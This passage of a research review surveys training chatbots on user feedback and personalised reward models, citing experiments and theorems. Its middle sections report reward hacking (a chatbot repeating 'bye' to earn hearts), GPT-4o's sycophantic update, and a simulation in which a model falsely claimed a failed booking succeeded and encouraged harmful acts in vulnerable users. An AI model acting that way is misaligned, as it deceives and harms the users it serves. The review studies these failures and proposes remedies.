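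The comparison runs suggest that the feedback plays a smaller role. When the model rewrote its responses without seeing the users' comments, the win rate still reached 46.3%, so the comments account for roughly 6 of the 20 points. When the team skipped its quality filter, which relies on a conventional reward model, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. In this system, users' comments therefore supplement pairwise training data but don't replace it.

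Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a similar experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints. A reward model given both the prompt and the complaint gave the higher score to the answers written with the complaint in view only 48% of the time. The team then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers. The table shows scores after training on WildChat.

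| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the complaint | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Seeing the complaint helped on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and hurt on WildBench, which has long, detailed ones. One explanation the team offers is that WildBench prompts already state what the user wants. A model trained on answers to unspoken wishes may learn to add things nobody requested. If one user asked for a shorter answer after seeing a long one, the next person with the same question may not want a short answer.

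Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use neither scores nor rewrites. They run the language model over the response twice, once with the original conversation x and once with the user's follow-up o added as a hint, and compare the probability of each token y_i:

$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

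Here y_{<i} stands for the tokens before y_i. A token that looks like a mistake in hindsight becomes less probable with the follow-up in the model's context, so A_i is negative and training suppresses the token. If its probability drops from 0.6 to 0.15, A_i is ln 0.25, or about −1.4. In the yes-or-no example, the unwanted words after "YES" would get negative values. An unrelated follow-up should barely change the probabilities, so the method doesn't need a separate class for neutral messages.

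After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of general helpfulness, and improved slightly on the other benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 point on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The gains are modest, but they required no reward model or labels. The team tested adaptation to individuals only with simulated users.

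### Learning from reactions

The largest live experiment used heart reactions instead of users' words. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RLUF and its test on the Meta AI chatbot, where users mark about one message in a thousand with a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million responses to predict the probability of a heart. All users share this model, so RLUF replaces annotators with users but doesn't personalise anything.

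Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product probably both give more hearts and return more often.

The reward model predicted the results of live tests very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts those tests found. However, none of those versions had been trained on the score, and it could become less accurate once a model is trained to maximise it.

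The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
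| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is statistically solid but small in absolute terms, about one extra heart for every 3,600 responses. It came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. At the lower weight, the score fell by 4%.

The last column records a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, in the worst cases turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

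*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a reaction, such as copying a response or clicking "like", as depending on both whether the user liked the response and whether they bothered to react. Suppose 90% of people like a tax answer and 1 in 1,000 of those leave a heart, while 60% like a farewell and 1 in 200 of those leave one. The farewell then gets more than three times as many hearts, although fewer people like it. To correct for this, a developer has to estimate how likely people are to react in each situation, including how likely they are to write thanks.

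### Pleased users are not always well served

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction could be the wrong target. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Many of the users who gave praise were thanking the chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request.

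OpenAI ran into the problem with a much larger audience when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, fully rolled out on April 25, 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

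The thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, each change had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI called its account an early assessment. The failure of the safeguards is better documented. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it because of those positive signals, but a trial that measures whether users are pleased will not detect that a model is too eager to please them.

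In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown in simulation that training on user ratings can teach a model to manipulate and deceive users. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in people who wanted approval for them.

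The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the users who rewarded it, even when they were only 2% of the simulated users, while behaving normally with the rest. The researchers had written these vulnerable users to be gullible and had put signs of this in their profiles, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. The result matters for personalisation because a system that keeps a profile of each user has more information for predicting who will reward bad advice. The harm would barely show in an average over all users.

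Defenders of user feedback can argue that paid annotators also like flattery and confident mistakes. Williams and colleagues agree that people can be manipulated into giving misleading feedback of almost any kind. But a developer can tell annotators to check the facts and give them time to do it, whereas the person with the failed booking was happy because they didn't know it had failed.

### Proposed remedies

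The simplest remedy is to give user reactions a small weight alongside other rewards. At a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes and little loss of helpfulness, although "bye" still appeared almost three times as often as before. They suggest, but haven't tested, a better design that would count the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is already high. A farewell would then earn credit when the user is leaving but not in the middle of a task.

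Filtering the training data has had mixed results. Correcting a few hundred complaints about refusals greatly changed Peng and colleagues' reward model, for better and worse, but filtering out unsafe examples helped only marginally in Han and colleagues' work. Williams and colleagues removed conversations that an AI judge found problematic, which helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation that the judge missed. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop the manipulation but improved the model's results on safety tests, which is arguably worse than no effect because the better results could hide the problem.

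OpenAI said it would change how it decides to launch a model. It would add tests for sycophancy, let poor behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, it also promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions. These steps address what went wrong in April 2025, but standard tests may not be enough, because Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on existing measures of sycophancy and toxicity.

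Han and colleagues also propose slower signals, such as trust or whether users come back, but warn that these are much harder to predict from a single response. Return visits are also ambiguous, since people come back to things that are bad for them. Asking users a week later whether the booking existed or the code still ran would be more informative, at least for tasks with a checkable result.

Developers could also treat complaints and praise differently, by learning mainly from complaints that have been verified. OpenAI remarks that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and many users who complain name a fault that someone can check, such as a wrong format or a program that crashes. Users who give praise rarely say what was good, and praise is the feedback a model can most easily get through flattery and false reassurance. Only about 1% of follow-up messages in WildChat contain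 praise, so developers would lose very little data.

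## The case for a reward model fitted to each user

Suppose 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. As Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a chatbot that can't tell users apart has no good option. If it always gives the majority's answer, 49% of users are unhappy every time. If it gives the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time, everyone is unhappy about half the time.

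Knowing who is asking helps only if people differ in stable ways. Let p_h be the chance that user h prefers response A to response B. The two sides below are the best achievable success rates without and with knowledge of the user:

$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}[p_h],\,1-\mathbb{E}[p_h]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p_h,\,1-p_h)\big]$$

In the earlier 60/40 example, knowing the user raises the success rate from 60% to 100% if each user always makes the same choice, and not at all if every user chooses A 60% of the time. Real populations are probably somewhere in between. If 60% of users choose A 80% of the time and the rest choose it 30% of the time, A still gets 60% of the votes, and knowing the user raises the success rate to 76%.

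The argument assumes that the chatbot has only two answers to choose from and can't ask the user which they want. It also assumes that the chatbot can learn a user's preferences from the few labels one person will give.

### Shared features and personal weights

To get by with few labels per user, Barreto and colleagues propose a reward-feature model. One large network, shared by everyone, turns each response into a short list of numbers called reward features. A user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

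$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here φ_k(x, y) is feature k of response y to prompt x, and w_{h,k} is how much user h cares about that feature. A feature might measure something like brevity. The network learns the features and every rater's weights together by minimising the usual Bradley-Terry loss, so nobody has to choose or name the features. The only extra data required is an anonymous ID showing which labels came from the same rater.

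For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, whose loss has no false minima to get stuck in. If d is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, a training step of size η is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot d)\big)\,d$$

Suppose the two features are brevity and formality, and a new user's weights start at zero. The user picks a response that is one unit briefer and one unit less formal than the alternative, so d = (1, −1). The model had given this choice a probability of 50%. With a step size of 1, the weights therefore move by half of d, to (0.5, −0.5). For the next pair with the same difference, w·d is 1, and the model gives the same kind of choice a probability of 73%.

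The reason for the user's choice is still unclear. They may care only about brevity, or only about formality. A pair in which one response is both briefer and more formal would help distinguish these explanations, and the current weights give each response in that pair a 50% chance of being chosen. If the user picks the brief, formal response, the weights become (1, 0), which attributes their choices entirely to brevity. If they reject it, the weights become (0, −1), which attributes their choices entirely to a dislike of formality. Well-chosen pairs can therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

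Barreto and colleagues also studied how to collect the training data. With m raters who each give n labels, the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on the whole population shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

V_within is how much the loss varies from label to label for one rater, and V_between is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Extra labels from the same raters reduce only the part of the gap due to V_within. If the two variances are equal, one label from each of 10,000 raters gives a gap about seven times smaller than 100 labels from each of 100 raters.

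When the features are unknown, developers need many raters and several labels from each, although the formula, taken literally, implies that one label per rater is best. With only one label per rater, the model could fit each label by adjusting that rater's weights, whatever the features were, so it would learn nothing about the features. The theory also gives a reason to keep a shared model where people agree, since personal weights then bring no benefit and generally require more data.

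To test the model, the team built artificial raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten choices from each of 500 new raters, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary shared reward model on the same ten choices did not improve its predictions. This suggests that the features the last layer uses have to come from training that distinguishes between raters.

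Given the same ten choices as examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than guessing. That comparison is a little unfair, because few people choose answers by counting adverbs, so a language model's knowledge of human tastes would be of little use. A more realistic test used existing reward models as simulated users, and the reward-feature model matched or beat the shared one in most cases. The team had first removed examples on which two or fewer of these simulated users disagreed with the majority, so the test covered only contested cases.

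A developer doesn't have to train a new language model for each user. Barreto and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, with the user's reward model choosing among up to 40 responses. As the number of candidates grew, the artificial users more often preferred this choice to the shared reward model's. The weighted sum also makes it easy to add developer-defined features, such as safety or factual accuracy.

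### What four systems store about a user

ARF-RLHF tries to track a user's preferences from the mood of their messages, but most personal reward models learn from the user's choices. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, independently arrived at the same weighted-sum structure as Barreto and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues call their system PReF. Researchers call such models low-rank because a few shared features account for everyone's rewards.

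*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which uses a second network to summarise a user's choices as a set of numbers. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the summary in plain English.

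The table uses results on Chatbot Arena and on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged chatbot responses. The teams used different tests, so the results can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Stored for each user | Labels from a new user | A main result from its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that sum to 1 | About 4 to 50 | Predicted 71.0% of new users' choices on PRISM; a shared model predicted 61.0% |
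| PReF | Weights that can be negative | 10 to 20 | Volunteers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time |
| VPL | Numbers computed from the user's choices | A few | 10–25% better than earlier RLHF methods |
| SynthesizeMe | A written profile and selected examples | Usually 5 to 15 | Raised an 8-billion-parameter judge from 53.7% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena |

All four teams report gains over models that ignore the user. But *Personalized Alignment Revisited* cites other work in which shared models often did as well or better.

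### The evidence for LoRe and PReF

LoRe starts from a frozen reward model and learns several basis rewards on top of it. Each user's reward is a weighted average of these. Because the weights can't be negative, LoRe can represent a user who dislikes what others like only if one of the basis rewards already scores responses the opposite way.

Bose and colleagues first tested LoRe on 1,000 new simulated users with nine labels each. When tastes were very diverse, LoRe predicted 93.3% of the users' choices and a shared model predicted 86.4%. When tastes were similar, LoRe predicted 96.1% and the shared model 93.1%. But the team had built every simulated user as a weighted average of ten reward models, the same structure that LoRe assumes.

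In a harder test with real people, Bose and colleagues learned the basis rewards from 20 workers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then fitted weights to 20 other workers using 50 labels from each. When the original workers had each supplied 100 labels, LoRe predicted 66.2% of the new workers' choices and the shared model predicted 60.0%. When they had each supplied 150, the figures were 66.7% and 64.3%, so LoRe's lead fell from 6.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

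LoRe scored ten points higher than the shared model on PRISM, even though new users supplied fewer than four labels on average. Both models computed linear scores from the same frozen network, so LoRe would be the same kind of shared model if it used one set of weights for every user. The gain therefore probably came from the personal weights, although ten points is surprisingly large for so few labels.

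PReF chooses its questions to get more out of each label. It tracks how uncertain each combination of weights is, then generates two responses that differ most along the most uncertain one. In the brevity and formality example, the question after the user's first choice would be about the brief, formal response. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Most of the PReF experiments simulated users with language models, because the training method needs many people to judge the same pairs and few public datasets have that. The exception is a study with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteers compared a personalised answer with GPT-4o's default one, and they preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

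This is good evidence that people liked the revised answers, even though PReF had learned its features entirely from simulated users. It is weaker evidence that personalisation helped, because changes that most people like would also beat the default. Giving some volunteers answers fitted to somebody else would have shown how much the personal weights contributed.

### VPL and written profiles

In VPL, an encoder network reads a user's labelled pairs and outputs a probability distribution over a vector z, which stands for whatever is distinctive about the user's taste. The reward model then takes z as an extra input. Training maximises

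$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid \text{labels})}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\text{labels})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is a standard one fixed in advance. The expectation is higher when z helps to predict the user's choices. The KL term keeps the encoder from drawing extreme conclusions from a few labels. Nothing has to be refitted for a new user, who only needs to supply some choices for the encoder to read. VPL can also represent tastes that aren't weighted sums of shared features.

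Poddar and colleagues found that binary labels give consistent users larger reward gaps than users who waver, so a language model trained on everyone's rewards will learn mostly from the consistent users. To prevent this, they use a pairwise classifier to keep every user's rewards within the same bounds.

Other teams' tests of VPL have had mixed results. In PReF's simulations, VPL's answers beat the original model's 78% of the time after five labels and 80% after ten, but then stopped improving. PReF's answers won 77% of the time after five labels, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues found that VPL correctly predicted 58.2% of new users' choices, fewer than the shared model did. On UltraFeedback, Barreto and colleagues found no real difference between VPL (61.5%) and their own model (61.6%), but they tested only users who were already in the training data.

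SynthesizeMe builds a reward model for each user by prompting a language model, without training on the user's data. Given each pair of responses and no information about the user, the language model guesses which one they chose and writes a reason. The system discards the reasons behind wrong guesses. It tries ten random selections of the remaining examples and keeps the one that best helps the model predict some of the user's other choices. The language model then writes a profile of the user from those reasons, and the system selects examples again, this time using the profile as well. To judge a new pair, the reward model is prompted with the profile and the selected examples.

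The examples seem to matter more than the profile, at least for large models. On Chatbot Arena, a judge with 70 billion parameters was right 56.7% of the time with no information about the user and 53.7% with only a profile. With only examples it reached 62.0%, and adding the profile left that unchanged. The 8-billion-parameter judge benefited from a profile, scoring 55.1% with examples alone and 61.6% when it also had a profile written with an improved prompt. These figures have margins of error of about 4 points.

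The scores are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which other AI judges disagreed. The Chatbot Arena users also had a median of just seven labelled pairs, so the best of ten selections may have scored highest by chance. Written profiles still have practical advantages. Users can read and correct them, which is hard to do with a list of weights, and developers can move them from one language model to another.

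### Why the training users need to differ

A low-rank model can only learn features on which its training users differ. Suppose every training user gives both brevity and formality a weight of 1. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two features. If the network overstates a response's brevity by one unit and understates its formality by one, none of these users' rewards change, so no amount of their data will reveal the error.

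*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (May 2026) turns this into a theorem. Let λ_i be user i's true weights and g the error in the learned features. User i's reward is then wrong by λ_i·g, and the average squared error over users is

$$g^{\top} G\, g, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_i \lambda_i^{\top}\big]$$

If G has full rank, meaning that users' weights point in enough directions to cover every feature, any error in the features changes at least one user's reward. With ten features, full rank requires at least ten users. The paper's condition is looser and covers only errors that would change some user's best response.

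The theorem concerns a system that keeps refitting its model to users' choices and uses that model to generate responses. Regret is the reward a user loses by getting the model's top response instead of their own favourite. If the diversity condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs; otherwise it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices. In a simulation with ten users, ten features and 400,000 choices, nearly all the regret came early.

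The paper calls the condition necessary and sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary looks weaker than it sounds. An error that doesn't change any current user's rewards can't change their favourite responses. The theorem also assumes that each favourite leads by some minimum margin, so very small errors don't change the favourites either. Under these assumptions the condition seems to hold automatically. The paper's result for a fixed dataset reaches its fast learning rate without requiring diversity.

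Diversity matters more for people who weren't in the training data, and the theorem covers only a fixed set of users. A newcomer who likes brevity and dislikes formality has weights (1, −1). Features learned from users with weights (1, 1) could be badly wrong for the newcomer, and more labels from that person wouldn't help while the features stayed frozen.

The same problem could affect plans to reuse features over long periods. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes learning the basis rewards once and then fitting weights to new annotators as society's values change, which takes far fewer resources than retraining. If people come to disagree about something on which the original annotators all agreed, the old features may not capture it. The proposal has been tested only on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries.

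Even with diverse users, the data don't determine the individual features. Shenfeld and colleagues note that transforming the features by any invertible matrix, and adjusting the weights to compensate, leaves every reward unchanged. This doesn't affect predictions, but a large weight on feature 3, for example, may have no simple meaning.

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the components more meaningful. Their reward model has several experts, each with its own scoring rule, and a router that weights the experts for each prompt. They added training penalties to make the router use fewer experts and the experts' scores differ more. Experts then specialised in subjects such as cooking or fiction, but overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

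The specialised experts were also easier to personalise. Refitting only the router on 50 examples of a new preference raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the same model without the penalties. The model learned these experts entirely from pooled choices, without rater IDs. This result qualifies Barreto and colleagues' finding that features learned without rater IDs were no use for personalisation, because the training method may matter as much as the IDs.

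### An impossibility theorem for binary choices

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) argues that binary choices are not enough for a model to adapt to an unfamiliar user. The paper uses a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that takes a user's past choices as part of its input and predicts the next one without being refitted. It assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

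Their theorem covers a very simple transformer with one layer and linear attention. Let d_j be the feature difference in the user's j-th comparison, and let z_j be 1 or −1 depending on which response they chose. For a new pair with difference d_q, the model predicts

$$\hat P = \sigma\!\left(\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j\Big)^{\!\top} U\, d_q\right)$$

The model averages a user's choices and converts the average into weights with a linear rule, which is fixed because the matrix U is the same for every user once training ends. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that for some populations this method predicts the wrong choice probabilities for some users, even with unlimited data.

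If responses differ in only one feature, and by one unit in every pair, the average of the signed choices approaches tanh(w/2), where w is the user's true weight. This is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4, so quadrupling the weight only about doubles the average. A rule that scales the average to give the first user the correct weight gives the second a weight of about 2.1. It then predicts that the second user will choose the better response 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%. With several features, the rule shrinks large weights more than small ones, which can make the model predict the wrong choice.

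The theorem doesn't show that the choices themselves contain too little information. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

$$\ln\frac{P(d)}{1-P(d)} = w\cdot d$$

where P(d) is how often the user picks the response that is ahead by d. Each difference gives one linear equation in the weights. With two features, a user who chooses the briefer of two otherwise similar responses 88% of the time, and the more formal one 73% of the time, must have weights of 2 and 1. In general, k features require k differences that point in independent directions, and logistic regression will find the weights as choices accumulate.

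Even the average that the simple transformer computes is enough to identify a user's weights. If the feature differences vary in every direction, as Sun, Xu and Wei also assume, this average is the gradient of a strictly convex function of the weights, so two users with different weights always have different averages. The simple transformer fails to recover the weights because it applies a fixed linear rule to a nonlinear relationship, and a model with a more flexible decoder could recover them. The paper's statement that adaptation is impossible "even with expressive transformer architectures" is therefore stronger than what it proves.

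As with any reward gap, the overall scale of the weights can be estimated only if the user's choices are sometimes inconsistent, but the weights' relative sizes are enough to rank responses. Estimating the weights may take far more data than a new user will provide.

### What response time adds

Sun, Xu and Wei's remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A larger reward gap Δ makes the evidence build up faster, so strong preferences produce quick choices. In suitable units, the average signed choice is tanh(Δ/2), the average time is tanh(Δ/2)/(2Δ), and dividing one by the other removes the curve:

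$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

Response time adds the most information when the gap between two responses is large, because users then choose the better one almost every time. When the gap grows from 4 to 8, the chance of choosing the better response rises from 98.2% to 99.97%, a change that would take thousands of choices to measure. But the average response time falls by almost half, from 0.12 to 0.06.

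However, the formula uses averages, and the proof takes them over many annotators who have the same weights and answer the same questions. A person who answers each question once gives only one response time per question, and an unusually quick choice would make the preference look much too strong. The guarantee therefore applies to a group of people with identical tastes, not to a reward model fitted to one user.

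The table shows how often the models predicted choices correctly. "Familiar" users resemble those in the training data, and "new" users don't. GPT-2 is a small language model with a standard transformer design.

| Test | Users | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, linear attention | Familiar | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| Simulation, linear attention | New | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulation, GPT-2 | Familiar | 92.5% | 90.5% |
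| Simulation, GPT-2 | New | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 | Familiar | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 | New | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped a great deal with new simulated users but slightly hurt predictions for users the model was trained on. GPT-2 isn't limited to a linear rule, so the theorem doesn't explain its poor result for new users. It may have learned a rule that fitted only the users in its training data. Running logistic regression on the same choices would show whether the labels or the transformer caused the poor result.

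The food data come from 42 people who chose between pairs of snacks, and the last two rows use 16 choices from each new group. With only four choices, using response times raised accuracy for new users from 58.1% to 60.5%. The features were the participants' earlier ratings of each food, so the model had a good deal of information about them before it received any choices. A chatbot developer would also have to learn the features.

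Sun, Xu and Wei acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably. Choosing between two long answers takes time mainly because the user has to read them, and a user who is interrupted will seem to have almost no preference. A developer would at least have to adjust for length and reading speed, or ask users directly how strong their preference is.

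## Whether pooled labels can tell error from lasting disagreement

Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair of responses favour A. If the other 40% are mistakes, the developer should correct them. If they come from people who prefer B, correcting them would erase their preferences, and fitting reward models to individual users makes more sense. The choice depends on why people disagreed, which the developer usually can't tell from a pool of anonymous labels.

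### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples are the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and random slips in their judgement. The paper proves that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, the voting rule mentioned earlier. Formally, this is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative:

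$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Where the training loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each response's reward is zero, which requires

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models generalise from sparse data, so their rewards follow the Borda ranking only approximately.

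Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. The table adds some invented values to their example, and each Borda count is an average over the other two responses.

| Response | Value to high-income users (80%) | Value to low-income users (20%) | Average value | Borda count |
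|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Deadlines | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |

The grant response has the highest average value and the lowest Borda count. The Borda count depends only on how each user ranks the responses, so it would be the same if low-income users valued the grant response at 4 instead of 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ignoring the strength of preferences can be good or bad, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

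The two rankings can differ even when the majority is right about every pair. In an earlier example, 51% of people ranked three responses A, B, C and 49% ranked them B, C, A. Suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 2 and 1. A then has the highest average value and beats each of the others by majority vote, but B has a Borda count of about 75% and A has 51%. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before training. That changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many other responses each response beats by majority vote and would pick A.

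Borda count and average value agree on the order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. In the college example it doesn't, because users differ far more about the grant than about anything else. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons affected by hidden context, however many it gets.

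### Distributional preference learning

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean score m and a standard deviation s for each response, and predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s suggests that hidden context strongly affects how people judge the response. Another version outputs a probability for each of several fixed scores.

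The team tested both on Anthropic's dialogue data, where some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They hid which question each annotator had answered. In the first version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and only 53% on the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the method had detected missing information.

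The extra information also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to a safe one 25% of the time. The fixed-score version did so 13% of the time when the team judged each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution, and it was only two points less accurate at judging helpfulness. When the team used average scores instead, the fixed-score version preferred the harmful response 32% of the time.

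A wide distribution of scores for a response doesn't show why people's judgements of it vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors as hidden context too, so a response may get a wide distribution because people have different tastes or because it is hard to judge. The spread is also hard to estimate from binary labels. If 60% of people choose A, a mean gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 fits as well as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10, so the model has to estimate the spread from patterns across many pairs.

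*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the mean-and-deviation version on MultiPref. It predicted only 53% of individual choices, against about 65% for Bradley-Terry models. When shown one contested pair and one on which annotators agreed, it picked out the contested one 55% of the time. A similar model trained on the full labels, which include ties and distinguish slight from strong preferences, scored 66% and 62% on the same two tests. Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance at finding contested pairs, even when trained on every annotator's label.

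### Three explanations for a 50/50 split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what anonymous binary labels leave open. In their model, a person asked to compare A with B answers +1 for A, −1 for B, or 0 for neither, which covers ties, refusals and pairs the person finds impossible to compare. The answer may vary from one occasion to the next. Let m(z) be person z's average answer and a(z) the chance that they answer 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

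$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}[m(z)], \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(z)]$$

The average direction μ shows which response people favour overall. Persistent disagreement τ measures how much average answers differ from person to person. The non-binary share α is how often people would rather not choose.

Most annotation screens force a choice. If people who would have answered 0 choose at random, the share of labels for A is (1 + μ)/2, which doesn't depend on τ or α. An even split therefore has at least three possible explanations:

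| | Everyone wavers | Two firm camps | Everyone is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choices for A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Persistent disagreement τ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-binary share α | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| People who change their answer when asked again | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| People who decline to choose if allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Mixtures are possible too. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination of α and τ within the limits α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² can occur. For a 60/40 split, μ is 0.2, so α can be anything from 0 to 0.8 and τ can be as high as 0.96. Collecting more anonymous labels gives a better estimate of μ but doesn't narrow these ranges.

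### What repeat questions and abstentions reveal

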